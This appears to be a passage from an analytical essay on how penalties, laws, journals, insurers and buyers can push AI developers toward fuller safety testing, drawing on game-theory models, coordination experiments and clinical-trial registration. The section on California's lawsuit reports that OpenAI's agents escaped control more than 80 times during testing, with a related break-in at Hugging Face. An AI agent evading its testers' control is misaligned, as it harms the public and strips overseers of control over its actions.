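A modest standard can lead to a stricter one. In the earlier example, partial testing led developers on to full testing because it gave the others the same benefits and so made full testing worthwhile. Zuckerberg called the Accord "a start", and the signatories have agreed to keep meeting to develop standards. The meetings alone won't raise the standard, but the auditors might if they publish their methods and train more people to use them, which would make thorough testing cheaper for everyone. However, if each auditor reports only to the company that hired it, no developer will learn whether its rivals do more than the minimum.

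## Changing what each practice costs

When developers can't convince each other that they will test fully, an outsider can penalize minimal testing. A regulator can fine a developer for it, a court can order changes, and a large customer can buy elsewhere. How big the penalty must be, and whether it can ever end, depends on whether the developers are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma.

### How large a penalty, and for how long

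In the six-developer model, a developer gains 2*n* − 7 by testing fully rather than minimally when *n* of its rivals test fully. A penalty on minimal testing increases that gain by the amount of the penalty.

| Penalty on minimal testing | Gain from full testing | Rivals that must test fully before a developer gains by joining | Can minimal testing by all six last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2*n* − 7 | 4 | Yes |
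| 4 | 2*n* − 3 | 2 | Yes |
| 8 | 2*n* + 1 | 0 | No |

A penalty of 4 for minimal testing lowers the tipping point but may change nothing else. If all six developers test minimally, each now gets 6 instead of 10, but a developer that tested fully alone would get only 3, so they could all continue testing minimally despite the penalty. However, a pledge by two developers to test fully would now be enough to draw in the other four, down from the four pledges needed without the penalty.

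A penalty above 7 on minimal testing removes the bad equilibrium. At 8, a developer whose rivals all test minimally gets 2 from doing the same and 3 from testing fully, so it switches regardless of what it expects its rivals to do. Once all six have switched, each gets 18 and nobody pays the penalty. The regulator can then abolish it, and the hysteresis that kept the industry at minimal testing will keep it at full testing, because a developer that cut back would still drop from 18 to 15.

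A much smaller penalty may be enough if developers have only private, slightly inaccurate estimates of what testing is worth. In that version of the model, they tested minimally because they would risk full testing only if it were worth an extra 2. A penalty just above 2 has the same effect as adding that much to the value of full testing.

In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the regulator can reduce the penalty but never remove it. Suppose again that full testing permanently costs 4 more. A penalty of 12 gets all six developers to test fully, and each then gets 14. If the regulator then abolishes the penalty, a developer that cuts back gets 15, so full testing collapses. The regulator can lower the penalty from 12 to 2, however, because a developer whose rivals all test fully gains only 1 by cutting back.

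A government that can't tell which game it faces could therefore lower the penalty in steps and watch what developers do. This is safer than letting the law expire on a fixed date, provided the government can see how much developers test.

The penalty a developer expects is what matters in all these cases, and it depends on the developer's chance of getting caught. If inspectors would catch only one hurried test in four, the fine has to be 32 to create an expected penalty of 8.

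### An experiment with temporary bonuses

Brandts and Cooper (2006), in *A Change Would Do You Good*, studied whether a temporary change in payoffs can get people out of a bad equilibrium. They put students in Barcelona and Cleveland into fixed groups of four to play employees of a firm for 30 rounds. In each round, each player chose to work hard for 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours and earned 200 points, minus 5 for each hour they chose, plus a bonus for each hour chosen by the group member who chose the fewest.

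The bonus was 6 points an hour for the first ten rounds. A player who moved from 0 to 10 hours alone lost 50 points, and one who moved along with the other three gained 10. Moving was worthwhile only for a player who was at least 94 percent confident that each of the others would move too. In the 2004 version of the paper, 45 of the 58 groups had a lowest effort of zero by the tenth round.

The experimenters then raised the bonus to 8, 10 or 14 points in 48 of the groups. At 14 points, a player needed to be about 71 percent confident in each of the others. (The 2004 version gives 76 percent, but its payoff table implies 71.) By round 20, the lowest effort had risen in 33 of the 48 groups. The lowest effort did not rise on average in the ten groups whose bonus stayed at 6, although they also had a break and an announcement.

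None of these bonuses removed the bad equilibrium, because a player who worked harder alone still lost 50 points. Larger bonuses worked no better than smaller ones. Of the groups that had been stuck at zero, 8 of the 14 with a bonus of 8 or 10 had all four players working 40 hours by round 20, compared with 7 of the 24 with a bonus of 14.

Brandts and Cooper conclude that the increase worked mainly as a signal to move together. Groups did best when several players responded at once by working at least 20 more hours. If they are right, a penalty of 4 in the six-developer model might achieve more than we would expect from the payoffs alone, as long as all six developers learn of it together.

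In 19 groups, the experimenters later cut the bonus from 14. Ten of those groups had the same lowest effort nine rounds after the cut as just before it. The hardest test was in the ten groups whose bonus went back to 6. Eight of them had raised their lowest effort above zero before the cut. Four of these eight kept or regained their level, and four fell below it. Cutting the bonus therefore mattered more in these groups than the paper's abstract suggests, which describes the effect as small. In theory, all eight could have kept their level, because the game was still a coordination game after the cut.

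In the earlier weakest-link experiment by Van Huyck and colleagues, players did not keep making high effort once it became costly again. But those groups were much larger, and their players saw only the group's lowest effort, whereas players in the groups of four saw everyone's. *Overcoming Coordination Failure in Firms and Organizations* (Brandts, 2009) adds that groups are much less likely to recover when players see only the lowest effort. A temporary penalty is therefore more likely to have a lasting effect on disclosure, which rivals can see, than on testing time.

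### Law as a signal

Like a bonus, a law can work as a signal, as the legal scholar Richard McAdams argues in *The Expressive Powers of Law* (2015). Two drivers who approach a junction from different roads both want to avoid a crash, but each would rather go first. A yield sign settles who goes first even when no police are around, because the driver without the sign expects the other to yield, and the other driver knows this. McAdams adds that a new law can also give people information, such as how risky an activity is or how many other citizens disapprove of it.

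McAdams and Janice Nadler tested the first idea in 2005 with a game in which two players want to avoid a clash but disagree about who should give way. A message that carried no penalty but pointed to one of the two peaceful outcomes made that outcome more common, even when the players could see that a random device had chosen it.

In a stag hunt between AI developers, a law with trivial fines could succeed if it names one practice and one starting date for everyone, because each developer would know that its rivals had read the same text. The same law would fail in a prisoner's dilemma. A law requiring each developer to publish a safety policy of its own choosing would be too vague, because it creates a shared expectation that everyone will publish something but none about how long anyone will test.

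### How medical journals changed trial registration

Drug companies and researchers can hide a clinical trial that turns out badly by never publishing it. Public registration before the first patient enrols makes this harder, because others can see which trials' results never appeared. A 1997 American law required registration for drug trials on serious or life-threatening conditions, and the government opened a registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000. *Number of Clinical Trial Registrations Increases* reports that in mid-2004, regulators found 95 percent of the National Institutes of Health-funded trials that had to be registered in the registry, but only 66 percent of those sponsored by drug companies.

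In September 2004, a committee of editors from some of the world's leading medical journals announced that their journals would refuse to publish any trial that began enrolling patients after 1 July 2005 unless its researchers had registered it first. Researchers had until 13 September 2005 to register trials already under way. At least one journal outside the group joined immediately, in the editorial *Tackling Publication Bias and Selective Reporting in Health Informatics Research*. Acting together helped because a journal that imposed the rule alone would have risked losing good papers to its competitors.

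In *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005) counted the records before and after the second deadline.

| | 20 May 2005 | 11 October 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| All registered studies | 13,153 | 22,714 |
| Treatment trials from US federal agencies | 8,688 | 9,796 |
| Treatment trials from industry | 2,064 | 4,734 |
| Treatment trials from universities, foundations and others | 273 | 4,825 |
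| Organisations registering studies | 667 | 1,969 |

Scandals over the drugs Vioxx and Paxil had also made registration more popular, but most of the increase came in the weeks around the editors' September deadline. The number of registered industry studies outside the scope of the 1997 law rose from 77 to 1,348. In *National registry has grown to near 30,000 studies*, Zarin, who ran the registry, says that the "avalanche of registration" began only after the editors' announcement. By 2007 the registry held more than 40,000 trials, according to Public Citizen's *A Policy Study of Clinical Trial Registries and Results Databases*.

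Some of the surge was a backlog of trials already under way. *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR* found that monthly registrations in Japan also peaked around September 2005, then stayed below 40 for about two and a half years.

The editors' penalty worked where the law had not, probably because it was hard to avoid. Researchers need to publish, and an editor can check a registration number in a minute. This looks more like a prisoner's dilemma than a stag hunt, since a company with a disappointing drug gains by hiding the trial whatever other companies do. If so, the journals have to keep enforcing the rule permanently.

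Medical journal editors have not consistently enforced their rule that trials be registered in advance. *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* cites a 2009 study in which 28 percent of trials in ten leading medical journals were unregistered. In *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ*, Blanco, Loder and colleagues (2026) followed 176 trials that were submitted to the journal between 2019 and 2021 and had not been properly registered in advance. Of these, 155 were later published, 96 of them in journals that claimed to follow the rule. Only about a sixth of the published papers disclosed the registration problem.

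Registration also didn't guarantee useful information. Zarin and colleagues found that companies left the main outcome blank in 24 percent of the treatment trials they registered between May and October 2005. A company that hasn't specified a main outcome can wait for the results and then present whichever outcome looks best. In May, Merck used vague terms such as "investigational drug" instead of a drug's name in 120 of its 132 records. By October it did so in one of 184, but Pfizer still did so in 32 of 299.

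The widest gap was in reporting results. At first, the registry recorded only that a trial existed. A 2007 law required the sponsors of many trials to post results there, usually within a year of finishing. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre reported in *The Lancet* in 2020 that 41 percent of the roughly 4,200 trials they checked had met the deadline, and 64 percent had reported results at all. The regulator could have fined late sponsors more than $10,000 a day but had not fined anyone.

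### The penalties AI developers face

No AI regulator has a sanction as simple as an editor's refusal to publish. The main legal instruments differ in what they cover and how anyone would discover a breach.

| Instrument | Practice | Whom it covers | How a breach would come to light | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Evaluation and disclosure | Developers offering such models in the EU, with stricter duties for the most powerful | Documents and model access that the EU's AI Office can demand; incident reports | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
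| California's SB 53 | Disclosure | Developers of the largest models, with most duties for those with revenue above $500 million | Published documents, incident reports, whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Disclosure | Large frontier developers | Published documents and incident reports to the state | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Evaluation and disclosure | Frontier developers | Annual audits | Audits start in 2028 |
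| California's suit against OpenAI | Evaluation, especially the security of tests | OpenAI only | OpenAI's own reports and a state investigation | No ruling |

The EU's fines are the largest, at up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU also comes closest to regulating the quality of tests. Developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them with up-to-date methods, try to make them misbehave, and reduce any serious risks they find.

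California's SB 53 was the first American law on frontier developers, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new model, it must also report how it assessed catastrophic risks and how much outside evaluators were involved. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is less than a day's revenue for a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, the smallest subject to all the law's requirements. The EU's maximum fine would cost the same developer about 11 days' revenue.

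SB 53 discourages developers from staying silent, but it can also weaken the promises it enforces, because specific promises carry more legal risk than vague ones. A developer that promises eight weeks of testing and delivers six has broken the law, while one that promises only "appropriate" testing has not. This may be one reason pledges to pause became vaguer as legal deadlines approached.

New York's law largely follows California's, with shorter deadlines for reporting incidents and fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Illinois's audits could add more, because an auditor inside the company can see what published documents leave out. But until 2028, Illinois will have no audit reports to show whether developers' tests are any good.

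The EU Act and the California and New York laws don't set a minimum testing time, although developers find it harder to reassure each other about testing time than about the other two practices.

### California against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July break-in at Hugging Face. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. The suit relies on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance, so it doesn't require a statute about AI. No court has ruled on the claims.

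The fines would be small. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* gives the penalty as $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted each of the roughly 80 incidents at issue as one violation, each of the two named OpenAI entities would owe about $200,000. A court could instead count, say, every misleading statement as a violation. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and change its practices. An order that stopped certain tests until the safeguards improved would cost OpenAI far more than the fines.

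Much of the evidence came from OpenAI, which had told the attorney general's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. A rival following the case could conclude that it should monitor its agents more closely, or that it should keep fewer records. Regulators can reduce the temptation to keep fewer records by punishing concealment more heavily than the incident itself.

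The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports an OpenAI spokesperson's claim that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major developer has found. If so, it is harder to argue that OpenAI was unusually careless, but a court may still decide that the whole industry has lagged, as in the case of the tugboats without radios. Such a ruling would change the expected costs of every developer that runs similar tests, although OpenAI is the only defendant.

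### Insurers and large buyers

Insurers could reward careful testing with lower premiums, but there is little sign that they do for frontier developers. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that several large insurers, including WR Berkley and Great American, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. A blanket exclusion gives developers no direct reason to test more, since it applies to careful and careless companies alike. It may encourage testing indirectly, because a business that can't insure against a chatbot's mistakes has more reason to ask how the developer tested the chatbot.

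Large buyers have more influence on disclosure, as the transparency index suggested. In December 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies to ask suppliers of language models for documents such as model cards. The memorandum's main purpose was to keep political bias out of government AI, so a supplier can satisfy it without saying much about dangerous capabilities. A buyer can discover missing documents by asking for them, but it can't easily find out whether the tests were hurried.

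### Where penalties go wrong

A legal minimum can lead developers that exceed it to do less. A developer that tests for eight weeks to impress its customers may see less point in doing so once a law requiring six weeks has reassured them about every developer. A small fine can also replace a sense of obligation. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini describe Israeli day-care centres that began to fine parents for collecting their children late. Late collections roughly doubled, and they stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. The parents apparently treated the fine as the price of a service. A developer could treat a $1 million fine the same way, and its practice would then remain worse than before even after the fine was dropped.

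This outcome is not inevitable. After the editors' announcement, companies registered many trials that the 1997 law did not cover. The danger is greatest where reputation already makes firms do more than the law would require. Among the practices discussed here, this applies mainly to leading developers publishing system cards.

Compliance only on paper is the more serious problem, because it happened with trial registration even though the penalty was strong and compliance was easy to check. Blanco and colleagues looked at 72 authors who had registered their trials late and had answered the journal's question about registration, and found that 60 claimed to have registered in advance. A developer's claim to have "conducted extensive safety testing" is much harder to disprove than a claim about a registration date.

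Audits help only if the auditor has no reason to please the company. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) tested this with factories in Gujarat, India. When factories chose and paid their auditors, the auditors routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit even though it was higher. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they inspected cut their pollution. The success of the AI audits promised in Illinois and under the White House Accord will also depend on who chooses and pays the auditors.

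Some developers will always be beyond a government's reach, but in the model, penalizing the others can be enough to get everyone to test fully. Suppose a penalty of 8 applies to only four of the six developers. All four test fully, and the other two then gain 1 each by joining them. If those two refuse to test whatever the others do, each of the four sees only three rivals testing and, without the penalty, would gain 1 by cutting back. The penalty could then fall to just above 1, but it would have to be permanent, even in a coordination game, where a temporary penalty can otherwise be enough.

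A rule that sets conditions for access can affect people in other countries. The EU Act applies to developers anywhere that offer their models in Europe, much as the journals' rule applied to anyone who wanted to publish in them. Fifty-two percent of the trials that universities, foundations and similar bodies registered between May and October 2005 took place outside the United States. But a developer can keep a risky model for internal use or release it only outside Europe, just as researchers *The BMJ* rejected found other journals.

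Governments may also hesitate to punish companies they depend on. The Los Angeles Times reports that AI companies attracted $366 billion of venture capital to California in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. California sued OpenAI anyway, and a year earlier Jenner & Block had reported that Attorney General Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and investigators with technical skills. He will need them to find breaches that companies don't report.

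Finally, rules can protect leading companies, which are among those asking for regulation. Grande (2026) reports in the legal news service Law360 that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI renewed their calls for tighter rules on 30 November. Their support doesn't reveal their motives. A developer might ask for a rule because it wants to test fully but fears being the only one to do so, like the hockey players in their secret vote, or because it wants to burden its smaller rivals.

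California's revenue threshold partly addresses this objection, because a start-up with a powerful model has lighter duties than OpenAI. But a well-funded laboratory with no product to sell yet also has these lighter duties, however dangerous its model might be. A threshold based on what the model can do would cover that laboratory, but someone would first have to test the model properly to know whether the rule applied.
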